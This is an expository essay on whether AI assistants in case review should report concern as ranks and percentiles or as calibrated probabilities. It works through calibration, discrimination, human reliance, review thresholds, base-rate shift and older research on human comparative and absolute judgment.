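# Relative and absolute reporting of uncertainty by AI assistants in case review

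## Two ways an AI assistant can report concern about a case

In case review, people examine a stream or batch of cases and decide which ones need action. Radiologists do it with scans, social workers with child-protection referrals, insurers with claims and lenders with applications. Usually, most cases are ordinary, and reviewers seldom have time to look hard at all of them. The number they can examine in a given period is their review capacity. *Ties at the Top* (2026), a paper on software security, treats that capacity as a fixed number of known software flaws that analysts pick for further assessment. A scoring system does well if many of the flaws it puts in that set later appear in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws.

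An AI assistant can help by indicating how much concern a case deserves. In a batch of 40 referrals, it might describe one as "third most worrying of 40" or as "6% likely to be a problem". The first is a relative report, which ranks the case among the others. The second is an absolute report, which does not depend on the other cases.

Each kind of report leaves something out. A reviewer can learn from the rank which two cases to open before this one, but not whether any of the 40 is a problem. Depending on the week, the third most worrying referral may be harmless, or the twentieth may be serious. If five more alarming referrals arrive overnight, this one drops from third to eighth, although nothing about the family has changed and the estimate is still 6%. But a reviewer who sees only the 6% cannot tell whether the case stands out, because that depends on the base rate, the share of all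 cases that are problems. If the base rate is 1%, this referral is six times as likely as the average one to be a problem; if it is 20%, the referral is less likely than average to be one. The reviewer also cannot tell from the 6% whether ten other referrals at 30% are waiting.

### Ranks, percentiles, ratios and labels

Relative reports come in several forms. A pairwise comparison ("this referral is more worrying than that one") carries the least information, and a rank orders a whole batch. A percentile gives the share of a reference group that scores lower, so it can be compared across batches of different sizes. A ratio compares the case's risk with that of a typical case.

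For example, criminal justice evaluators have long reported a single score in all these ways. The score comes from Static-99R, a scale for estimating whether a person convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) labels a score of 4 "above average risk". It places that score at the 79.6th percentile, because 74.3% of people score lower, 10.7% score the same, and the workbook counts half of those ties as lower. The risk ratio is 1.94 compared with a person who has the middle score of 2. For people who score 4, the predicted rate of sexual reoffending within five years is 9.2% in ordinary correctional samples and 17.3% in a group with high risk and need.

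A reader needs the base rate to convert a ratio to an absolute risk, even though a ratio seems more informative than a percentile because it gives a size as well as a position. In the ordinary samples, a score of 2 has a five-year rate of 4.6%, and 1.94 times that is 8.9%, close to the workbook's 9.2%. The same multiplication in the high-risk group gives about 22%, well above the 17.3% in the table, so a ratio from one population may not hold in another.

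Percentiles and probabilities can also leave very different impressions of the same case. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given software flaw within 30 days. Most flaws score very low. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, note that a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation sits at about the 88th percentile of all scored flaws. AUSCERT (2024), an Australian security response organisation, illustrates its bulletins with a flaw marked "0.2% (51st)", a one-in-500 chance that still ranks above half of all flaws. Anyone with the full set of probabilities can compute the percentiles, but the reverse is impossible. Percentiles also change when an organisation ranks only the flaws in its own systems. Romanosky and Jacobs therefore recommend giving the probability and adding the percentile whenever possible,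 and GitHub's *Dependabot helps users focus on the most important alerts* (2025) describes a tool that shows developers both.

A label such as "high risk" is harder to classify because it may rest on either an absolute or a relative report. In medicine it often rests on a probability. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use "high risk" for patients whose estimated probability reaches a chosen threshold, which should reflect how serious each of the two possible mistakes would be. Helmus and colleagues suggest that a jurisdiction with intensive treatment places for a tenth of its caseload might define a risk level as the top 10% of scores. CERT/CC's *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier* likewise sorts software flaws into quarters by percentile and raises the urgency of those in the upper two. CERT/CC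 warns that this sample rule is too aggressive, since it could raise the urgency of half of all flaws.

With a rank cut-off at the top 10%, four referrals in every batch of 40 are labelled "high risk", even in a week with few serious cases. With a probability cut-off, the count can be zero one week and fifteen the next. A reviewer who does not know which rule was used cannot tell whether four flags are routine or a sign of trouble. The Government of Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* (2009) reports that even within one profession, different evaluators use "low risk" and "high risk" to mean different things, and that different decision-makers draw different conclusions from the same report. It recommends giving each label an explicit numerical definition.

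### The chance of a problem and the sureness of the answer

An AI assistant can described how likely a case is to be a problem ("6% likely to be a problem") or how far its own answer can be trusted ("this estimate is reliable"). People easily confuse the two, partly because both can appear as a percentage. A reviewer who sees "no problem found, 94% confidence" might read it as a 6% chance that the case is a problem, or as a claim about how dependable the assistant's estimate is.

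*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives the example of an employer who asks a language model how likely a job applicant is to perform well. Some applicants with the same CV will do well and others won't, so even the best possible model must often give a middling probability. A perfect model could be certain, however, on an exam question with one correct answer. In case review, a middling probability therefore doesn't by itself show that the AI lacks the ability to assess the case.

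The second kind of uncertainty has to be reported with a separate number. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan et al., 2026) replaces the single probability with a distribution over the values that the probability might take. It uses the Beta distribution, whose two parameters work roughly like counts of past cases with and without the event. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points, much as if the first estimate rested on fifty comparable cases and the second on five. A reviewer who sees only "60%" would treat them alike, though a closer look is more likely to change the second estimate. On questions from two forecasting platforms, the paper's estimated spread predicted a forecast's error more reliably than the confidence that language models stated in words.

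### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties of the AI's scores determine how much a reviewer can rely on either report as stated, and a system can have one property without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event occurs. An AI is calibrated if P(problem | score = *r*) = *r* for every score *r* it gives. Of all the referrals scored at 6%, about six in a hundred should turn out to be problems. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) points out that we can observe whether an event happened to an individual, but not the individual's probability of it. No single outcome can therefore show that "6%" was wrong, so evaluators have to check calibration over many cases. They also have to check it in the right population, as the two reoffending rates for a Static-99R score of 4 show.

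Discrimination is how well the scores rank problem cases above ordinary ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen problem case scores above a randomly chosen ordinary one.

Suppose an AI scores four referrals: A at 30%, C at 10%, B at 6% and D at 2%. A and B later prove to be problems, while C and D do not. Pairing each problem case with each ordinary one gives four pairs. The problem case has the higher score in three of them (A and C, A and D, B and D) and the lower score in the fourth (B and C), so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ordering would give 1, and scores that do not separate the cases at all would give 0.5.

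Dividing all four scores by 100 keeps them in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.75, but the AI now puts the most worrying referral at 0.3%. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against the more extensive surgery. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes a milder failure, in which a model predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two patients whose observed risks are 70% and 10%. The order and the sevenfold ratio are right, but both predictions are ten times too low.

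The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. An AI that gave every referral the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated, as Cruz and colleagues note, but useless for deciding which to open first. A rank therefore needs only good discrimination. A reviewer can take a probability literally only if it is calibrated, and she can learn something about the particular case from it only if it also discriminates between cases.

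### Relying on the AI too much or too little

Reliance is a reviewer's behaviour in following or overriding the AI's recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer who is short of time may follow an AI that she does not much trust.

For a single recommendation, researchers usually define over-reliance as following the AI when it is wrong and under-reliance as disregarding it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, still uses definitions of this kind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first judgment already agrees with the AI's advice.

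How often people follow an AI's recommendations is by itself a poor measure of how well they decide. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person who follows seven of the ten. If she follows the seven right ones and overrides the rest, all ten decisions are correct. If she follows the three wrong ones and four right ones, only four decisions are correct, though she has still followed 70% of the recommendations.

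The errors are harder to see in a queue. Suppose reviewers have time for ten of the 40 referrals and work from the top of the AI's list. If a serious case is ranked 31st, nobody opens it. This too is over-reliance, because the reviewers skipped the case due to its low rank, although no one accepted an explicit recommendation to close it. An experiment that compares people's judgments before and after they see the AI's advice would not detect this error, since the reviewers never formed a judgment about the case. Under-reliance in a queue might mean reading cases in order of arrival while a correctly flagged one waits.

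Yet the outcome alone cannot show that the reviewer did anything wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice, that the borrower is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-based definition, the loan officer was right to follow the AI in the first case and wrong in the second, though no one could have told the two apart. Similarly, if a reviewer closes a hundred referrals with well-calibrated scores of 6%, around six will prove to be problems, and an outcome-based count will record each of those as over-reliance even if closing all hundred was the best available policy. Fok and Weld would instead judge the strategy, and consider it appropriate to follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person.

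*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. It compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first judgment and the AI's recommendation, knows how often each is right in such cases, and picks whichever has the better expected result. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI. A person over-relies if her level is above the rational decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below.

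To illustrate the method, suppose that a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 60 of them the file is complete, and the AI is right 80% of the time. In the other 40 the file has gaps, and the AI is right only 30% of the time. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on the complete files and the reviewer on the rest, and gets 76 right on average. Always following the AI would get 60 right, so combining the two judgments well adds 16 correct decisions. The actual reviewer follows the AI in 80 disagreements, which is 20 too many. If she had chosen those 80 as well as possible, she would have got 68 right. But she ignores whether the file is complete, so she gets 56.

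Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts. The drop from 76 to 68 is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The drop from 68 to 56 is what they call discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Discrimination here means the reviewer's ability to tell good advice from bad, not the discrimination of the AI's scores. They divide each loss by the 16 cases at stake, which gives 0.5 and 0.75.

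Separating how often people follow an AI from which of its answers they accept can change the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have helped little.

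The framework assumes that the person has already judged each case, which is rarely true of a queue. We can still use its test and ask whether a well-informed reviewer with the same list and hours would have left number 31 unopened. She probably would have if nothing distinguished it from the other low-placed referrals. But if the title line mentioned an earlier injury to the child, she would have opened it, and leaving it unopened was a fault.

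### Two questions for the evidence

Research on AI-assisted case review can test whether an AI score or ordering helps reviewers compared with working without it, or whether a rank helps them more than a probability. For instance, a hospital might introduce worklist prioritization, which reorders the queue so that reviewers read the flagged cases first, and compare delays before and after. Shorter delays would show that the new ordering worked better than the old queue, but not that a rank works better than a probability, because no one in the study saw the probabilities.

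The other question is whether one format works better than the other. To answer it, researchers have to give some reviewers the relative report and others the absolute one, using the same AI and scores, and compare their decisions. Such studies are less common, and many measure impressions instead of decisions. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises one in which potential jurors rated an offender's risk. They seemed more receptive to category labels than to statistical explanations, and they either neglected risk ratios or misunderstood them. However, jurors who find a label easier to absorb do not necessarily judge the risk more accurately. The experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed do not answer the question either, because they gave people recommendations or risk estimates for one case at a time,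 and none compared a rank with a probability.

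## What a rank and a probability can each tell a reviewer

Using decision theory, we can compare ranks and probabilities directly by calculating how well a reviewer could do with each if she made the best possible use of it. Real reviewers may do worse with either, so the results show what is achievable and do not predict behaviour.

### When to open a case

Suppose that opening a case costs *c*, in staff time or any other unit, and that catching a problem is worth *L* in the same unit. If the case has probability *p* of being a problem, and a review always finds a problem that is there, opening it brings an expected gain of *pL* − *c*. The reviewer should therefore open the case when

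*p* > *c*/*L*.

If catching a problem is worth 20 times what a review costs, a case is worth reviewing when the probability of a problem is above 5%. If reviews find only half of the problems, this threshold doubles to 10%. The reviewer needs a probability to apply this rule, but she can apply it to one case without knowing anything about the others.

Medicine has long used rules of this kind. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating a patient without further tests. Van Calster and Vickers explain in *Calibration of risk prediction models* that people can choose a threshold without putting a number on how bad either mistake is. A doctor who would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer has in effect chosen a 20% threshold. By the same reasoning, a 5% threshold suits a reviewer who would open at most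 twenty cases to find one problem.

Now suppose the team will open exactly *k* cases and every problem is worth the same. The reviews cost *kc* whichever cases the team picks, so it gains most from the *k* cases with the highest probabilities, and it needs only the ranking to find them. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, study which AI-generated answers to check when there is time for only a few, and note that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores selects the same answers. So an AI could halve or square all its probabilities and the team would still open the same cases.

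Ranking protects a reviewer only from errors that leave the cases in the same order. If an AI overstates the risk of referrals from schools but not of those from hospitals, the school referrals move up the list and the team opens the wrong cases. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) notes the same limit for its ranking of software changes.

Many teams can review at most *k* cases and also have other uses for their time. They should work down the list until they have opened *k* cases or reached the probability threshold, whichever comes first. They need the rank to order the cases and the probability to know whether to stop before *k*. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show how to calculate how much benefit a model can still deliver under such a limit. If teams nearly always reach the limit first, the probability adds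 little. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) searched for the best cut-offs under fixed resources and found that capacity determined the cut-off in most of the settings it tested, whatever the relative weights on safety, efficiency and equity.

Even with a fixed capacity, the best number of cases to flag may differ from the number of places. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a service with 20 places, which people can request whether or not the AI has flagged them. Flagging the top 10% leaves places empty. Flagging the top 20% brings 20 requests, eight of them from people the AI did not flag. Flagging the top 30% brings 25 requests, only seven of them from people the AI did not flag, so more places go to those who would benefit most. At 40%, the flagged group includes so many people who would benefit little that they take places from people who would benefit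 more.

### Ten cases over two days

An invented example shows what each rule can cost. An AI assesses five referrals on Monday and five on Tuesday, with these true probabilities of being a problem:

- Monday: 40%, 30%, 10%, 6%, 2%
- Tuesday: 4%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 1%

Each review again counts as a loss of 1 and each caught problem as a gain of 20. A reviewer who knows the probabilities opens Monday's first four cases and none of Tuesday's. She can expect to catch 0.86 problems, for a net gain of 13.2 (17.2 minus 4 for the reviews). A reviewer who sees only each day's ranking and opens the top two cases from each day can expect to catch 0.77 problems, for a net gain of 11.4 (15.4 minus 4). She can expect to catch fewer because she opens Tuesday's 4% and 3% cases instead of Monday's 10% and 6% cases.

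The threshold rule loses its advantage if the AI exaggerates the probabilities. Tripling the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), turns a true 2% into a stated 5.8%, so eight cases exceed the threshold. Multiplying the odds by six puts even the 1% cases above it.

| What the reviewer goes by | Opened Monday | Opened Tuesday | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, 5% threshold | 4 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Top two each day | 2 | 2 | 11.4 |
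| Odds three times too high, 5% threshold | 5 | 3 | 11.4 |
| Odds six times too high, 5% threshold | 5 | 5 | 9.8 |
| Odds nine times too low, 5% threshold | 1 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Top four of both days together | 4 | 0 | 13.2 |

None of these distortions changes the order of the cases, so the ranking rules give the same result each time. In this example, a probability is better than a daily rank if the AI overstates the odds by a factor of less than about 2.6. The two are equal between about 2.6 and 5.2, and the probability is worse above that. If the days were more alike, the daily rank would lose less, and a smaller error would cancel the probability's advantage.

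*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two conditions that show where the daily ranking goes wrong. Selecting cases is better than opening none only if the share of problems among the opened cases is above the threshold. It is better than opening all only if the share among the unopened cases is below the threshold. On Tuesday the two opened cases average 3.5%, so the reviewer should have opened none. On Monday the three unopened cases average 6%, so opening all five would have been better than opening two (12.6 against 12). She cannot learn either fact from the ranking, because a list numbered from one to five looks the same on both days.

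The team can recover the full 13.2 by ranking both days together, but it then has to hold Monday's cases until Tuesday, and that delay has its own drawbacks. It also has to choose the right number of cases to open. Opening the top six of the ten would add Tuesday's 4% and 3% cases and lower the total to 12.6.

The direction of the AI's error matters too. Van Calster and Vickers took perfectly calibrated risks for 500,000 simulated patients at a time and distorted them without changing their order. The distortion always reduced the benefit of using the model, though less so when the model discriminated well. Overstated risks sometimes made using the model worse than treating nobody when the threshold was above the base rate, and understated risks sometimes made it worse than treating everybody when the threshold was below the base rate. In the ten-case example the base rate is 9.9% and the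 threshold is 5%, so exaggeration at worst makes the reviewer open everything, which yields 9.8, while understatement can leave her with 7 or even nothing.

However, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that probabilities only need to put cases on the correct side of the threshold. If an AI gave Monday's first referral a probability of 70% instead of 40%, that would not change whether it is reviewed, but giving the fourth 4% instead of 6% would mean missing a worthwhile review. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise finds that errors matter most for risks close to the treatment threshold.

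### The cases nobody opens

A reviewer who has finished the top of the list may want to know whether to go on. Let *b* be the share of cases she has opened, *R* the share of all problems that were among them, and π the base rate. Gulati and Wunder prove that the share of problems among the unopened cases is

π(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*).

Suppose a reviewer has opened the 10 highest-ranked of 40 referrals, which typically contain 70% of the problems, and will stop when fewer than 5% of the remaining referrals are likely to be problems. If the base rate is 10%, about 4% of the remaining referrals are problems, and she could reasonably stop. If it is 20%, about 8% are, and she should continue. The ranking is equally good in both cases, so she cannot decide from the ranking alone.

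The AUC is a poor guide to *R* because it reflects the average of *R* over every possible capacity. On one set of mathematics questions, Gulati and Wunder compared two ways of scoring an AI's answers and could not establish a difference in AUC. But when only 5% of the answers could be checked, one method caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. A team choosing a ranking system should therefore test it at the capacity the team has.

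### When some problems are worse than others

The capacity rule changes when the stakes differ between cases. If catching the problem in case *i* is worth *L*ᵢ, and all reviews cost the same, the team should rank cases by *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ instead of *p*ᵢ.

With this change, exaggerated odds can change the ranking. Suppose Monday's 6% referral concerns a baby, and a problem there would be four times as serious, so *L* is 80. Its expected value is 0.06 × 80 = 4.8, below the 30% referral's 0.30 × 20 = 6. If the AI triples all odds, the stated probabilities become 16% and 56%, and the expected values become about 12.9 and 11.3. The order of the expected values has reversed, although the AI still ranks the two probabilities correctly.

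If an AI multiplies each case's probability by its seriousness and gives only the resulting order, a reviewer can't correct the list when she knows something about the stakes that the AI doesn't, such as a new baby in the household. She can't tell from "first" and "fourth" whether the first case is twice or fifty times as likely to be a problem, so she doesn't know whether a fourfold difference in seriousness should change the order. She could work this out if she had the probabilities.

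The value of a review also depends on whether it will change anything. Gulati and Wunder show that when a system can use extra computation on some of its answers, the answers most likely to be wrong are not always the best ones to recompute, because some will be wrong again. Similarly, a family may be at high risk, but another review of its file may add little if a social worker already visits every week.

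### Scores from people who use the scale differently

When several people or systems share the scoring, one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 4. A common response is to discard the scores and keep only each rater's ranking, which doesn't depend on how generous or strict the rater is. Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that this loses useful information, even if nobody knows anything about how the scales differ.

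The simplest setting has two cases and two raters. Each rater scores one case, and a coin flip decides who gets which. Either rater would give the more serious case a higher score, but their scales can differ in any other way. Since neither rater scores both cases, their rankings don't show which case is more serious, and a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guess.

When two raters each score a different case, choosing the case with the higher score may be no better than guessing. If one rater's scores are always above the other's, the higher score shows only which rater scored which case. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing, but a partly random rule is. This rule chooses the higher-scoring case with probability (1 + *w*(*g*))/2, where *g* is the gap between the scores and *w* is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to,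 but not including, 1. One such function is *g*/(1 + *g*).

For example, suppose the true seriousness of case A is 0.8 and that of case B is 0.3. The strict rater reports the true value and the generous rater adds 1. If the strict rater gets A, the scores are 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. B wrongly scores higher, but only by 0.5, so the rule still chooses A with probability 1/3. If the generous rater gets A, the scores are 1.8 for A and 0.3 for B. A correctly scores higher by 1.5, so the rule chooses A with probability 0.8. On average, the rule is right about 57% of the time.

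The rule works because each rater would score A above B. If the higher score is misleading under one assignment, it must be correct under the other, and by a larger gap. The rule gives large gaps more weight than small ones, so it gains more from the correct score than it loses from the misleading one. Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists in which each rater scores a pair of cases. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method is better than any that uses only the rankings.

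The guarantee can mean making more errors than choosing the higher score would. In a simulation of the two-case setting, one version of the rule made about a quarter fewer errors than guessing when the raters' scales agreed, whereas choosing the higher score would have made none. With one biased rater, the same version made about 9% fewer errors than guessing.

The result also applies less widely than the title might suggest. When one AI scores a whole batch on one scale, the scores and the ranking put the cases in the same order. The proof also assumes that cases are randomly assigned to raters. Referrals do not arrive on Monday or Tuesday at random, so the theorem does not guarantee a better merged list if the AI's scale has drifted overnight.

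People may make fewer mistakes when they compare two cases directly than when they score each one, so a ranking built from comparisons could be more accurate than one derived from scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, modelled both methods and found that their errors depend in the same way on the number of cases and judgments. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows formally that comparisons are more accurate when their noise is low enough relative to that of the scores.

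### Ways to give a rank a level

Comparisons alone cannot show how serious a whole batch is. In statistical models that turn comparisons into scores, such as Bradley-Terry, adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. Shah and colleagues therefore set the average score to zero by convention, so a batch of grave cases and a batch of trivial ones would both average zero. AI systems trained only to rank have a similar limitation, and *MLPlatt* (2026) warns that their raw scores can't be read as probabilities.

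One remedy is to include the same reference cases in every batch. Suppose a team has a past referral whose risk is exactly at its 5% threshold. The AI ranks it with the new referrals, and reviewers open every case ranked above it. In the ten-case example, they would open four cases on Monday and none on Tuesday, for the full 13.2, without seeing any probabilities. The team needs only a few reference cases, but it has to know their risk, either from the outcomes of many similar referrals or from expert judgment. Using several is safer than using one, because a single misplaced reference case moves the cut-off for the whole batch.

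A team can also fit a calibration curve, which converts scores to probabilities using past cases with known outcomes. MLPlatt does this for systems that rank items by how likely users are to click on them. In *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) instead build calibration into training, and report nearly optimal results for both the ranking and the scale. Fitting a curve requires outcomes across the whole range of scores, so a team that has only opened top-ranked cases would have to open some low-ranked ones at random.

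The curve also has to start from the AI's scores, not from positions in the list. In the ten-case example, the average probability is 22% for first place, 16.5% for second, 6% for third and 3.5% for fourth. A reviewer who applied the 5% threshold to these averages would open three cases every day, for a net value of 11.8. This is slightly better than opening two, but the reviewer would still treat Monday and Tuesday alike.

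The AI could also state how many problems it expects in the batch, which would be 0.88 on Monday and 0.11 on Tuesday. If the ranking is right and the expected number is *N*, the case in position *i* cannot have a probability above *N*/*i*, because every case above it is at least as likely to be a problem. With one expected problem among 40 referrals, no case from position 20 down can exceed 5%, so a reviewer with a 5% threshold can stop after position 19. But the expected number may not be enough to decide whether to review the first case. On Tuesday, that case could have any probability from 2.2% to 11%. The expected number can come from the past base rate or from the sum of calibrated probabilities, and both require known outcomes.

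### When the base rate changes

How these methods fail depends on why the base rate changed. Suppose more of the referrals are alarming, but a referral with given features is as likely to be a problem as before. The reference cases and the calibration curve still hold, and only an expected number of problems calculated from last year's base rate is wrong.

The result is different if problems become more common while problem cases and ordinary cases each look the way they always did. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines this as prior probability shift, also called label shift. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is a problem rise by the same factor for every case. That factor is the new odds of the base rate divided by the old. If the base rate goes from 10% to 20%, its odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, and the factor is 2.25.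 A referral that used to be 5% likely to be a problem is now 10.6% likely. The order of the cases is unchanged, but a reference case that marked 5% is now too high in the list. To keep opening every case with a risk above 5%, reviewers would need to open everything that would once have scored above about 2.3%. An old calibration curve understates every risk in the same way.

Flores and colleagues give this correction in general form, but it requires the new base rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola's *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to estimate that rate from cases whose outcomes are still unknown, even with an uncalibrated AI. Suppose an AI flagged 80% of problem cases and 10% of ordinary ones in earlier checks. At a base rate of 10%, it flags 17% of all cases. If it starts to flag 24%, the new base rate is (24 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 20%. With a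 single batch of 40 cases, this estimate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a team would need hundreds of cases. The method also fails if problem cases start to look different. In simulations reported in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), several other methods of estimating the share of positive cases became less accurate as the bias in the AI's probabilities grew.

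For current AI systems, poor initial calibration may matter more than a moderate change in the base rate. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) describe a bank that sends customer messages to a human whenever its AI is less than 90% confident. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. To simulate such changes, the researchers resampled five public datasets and tested several models, including a commercial model called Jev. On a hate-speech dataset, the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy was 27.1 percentage points after the shift. A correction that needed no labelled cases reduced the gap to 25.4 points, while recalibration with labelled cases reduced it to 7.1. On financial news, a moderate shift raised the error rate among answers that passed a confidence cut-off from 20.5%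 to only 20.9%.

Van Calster and Vickers describe a model, built on Norwegian patients, that estimated whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, which would make surgery unnecessary. The tissue was benign in 52% of the Norwegian patients but in only 27% of a group in Indiana. At some thresholds, using the model in the Indiana group was worse than treating all patients alike. Recalibration removed this harm, although the researchers fitted and tested the new curve on the same patients.

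New outcomes do not show why the risks changed. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a hospital that recalibrates another hospital's cancer model because the two grade tumours differently. If it is about to adopt the other hospital's grading method, the original model will soon be the better one. They also cite models of prostate cancer risk. Research studies record almost any family history of the disease, while clinics tend to record only striking cases, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk in a clinic. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor would not correct this. The ranking could also be wrong, because patients with a recorded family history should move up relative to those without one.

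## Laboratory and field research on how people compare and rate

Whether comparing cases gives a more accurate ranking than scoring them depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is. Researchers have studied that noise since the nineteenth century, at first with simple stimuli such as weights and later with handwriting, exam scripts and asylum decisions. Their research shows how people judge cases unaided, both side by side and one at a time. No participants were shown an AI's output, so the research cannot show whether an AI score helps reviewers, or whether a rank helps more than a probability.

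### Thurstone's model of comparison

People who compare the same two objects many times do not always give the same answer. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that an object makes a slightly different impression each time. The impressions vary around a typical value *S*, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the person picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. Let *x* be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of comparisons object 1 wins (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%). Then

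*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x* √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂),

where *r* is the correlation between the errors in the two impressions.

If every object has the same σ and the errors are independent, the gap is 1.414*x*, measured in units of σ. Suppose a reviewer finds referral A more worrying than B in 84% of comparisons, and B more worrying than C in 69%. The values of *x* are 1 and 0.5, so the gaps are about 1.41 and 0.71. The gap between A and C is their sum, 2.12, so the model predicts that she will put A above C 93% of the time. The gaps can be measured only because her judgments vary; if she put A above B every time, the comparisons would show the order but not the size of the gap.

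Comparing can be more accurate than scoring partly because the errors in two judgements made together can be correlated (*r*). Thurstone describes a person who looks at two handwriting specimens in an unusually generous mood. Both look better than usual, so the mood has little effect on which one the person prefers. Suppose case A is truly one σ more worrying than case B. A reviewer whose errors are independent, perhaps because she scores the cases on different days, will put A higher 76% of the time. If she sees them together and *r* is 0.5, this rises to 84%. Thurstone also allowed for contrast, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, but expected the effect to be slight for material as complex as handwriting.

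The share of wins can mislead when some objects are more ambiguous than others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers, describes three specimens, A, B and C. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B equally often, but the gap between B and C is 50% larger than the gap between A and B because impressions of the later specimens vary more. The same might be true of referrals with patchy files.

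### Rating one item at a time

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people judged one item at a time and named its level. In one, listeners gave each tone a number according to its pitch. They never confused two or three different tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

Miller measured these limits in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, two bits among four, and three bits among eight. The limit for pitch was about 2.5 bits, equivalent to sorting tones into six classes without error. The limit was about five classes for loudness and about four for saltiness. The highest limit, 10 to 15 classes, was for the position of a pointer between two marks. The average across all the qualities Miller listed was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 classes.

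In one experiment on judging the position of a marker, people who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed about as much information as people who could give only the positions that occurred. A team that asks social workers to rate concern from 0 to 100 may therefore learn little more than it would from a seven-point scale.

These limits apply to items that differ in only one respect. When tones varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could identify about 150 classes. Referrals differ in far more ways, so reviewers can tell many of them apart, but an overall rating of concern puts them all back on one scale. The limits also don't apply to reading printed numbers. Anyone can tell 6% from 7%, although interpreting either figure is harder.

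*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) notes that people can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the experiment, yet confuse them when they belong to a larger set. Spreading the tones further apart hardly helps once neighbours are easy to distinguish, so the difficulty of naming levels does not seem to come from the senses. The paper proposes that people have no lasting memory of absolute levels and instead judge how far the new item is from the last one, then add that difference to the last correct answer. Someone who has just learned that the previous line was number 3, and thinks the new one is two steps longer, would answer 5.

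This would explain why earlier items affect the answers. People tend to place an item too close to the one just before it and, to a smaller extent, too far from the ones before that. Stewart and colleagues saw strong sequence effects in every experiment of this kind they could find, except where people make no errors. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, by the same researchers, reports strong effects when people sort items into categories, a task closer to deciding which cases need action.

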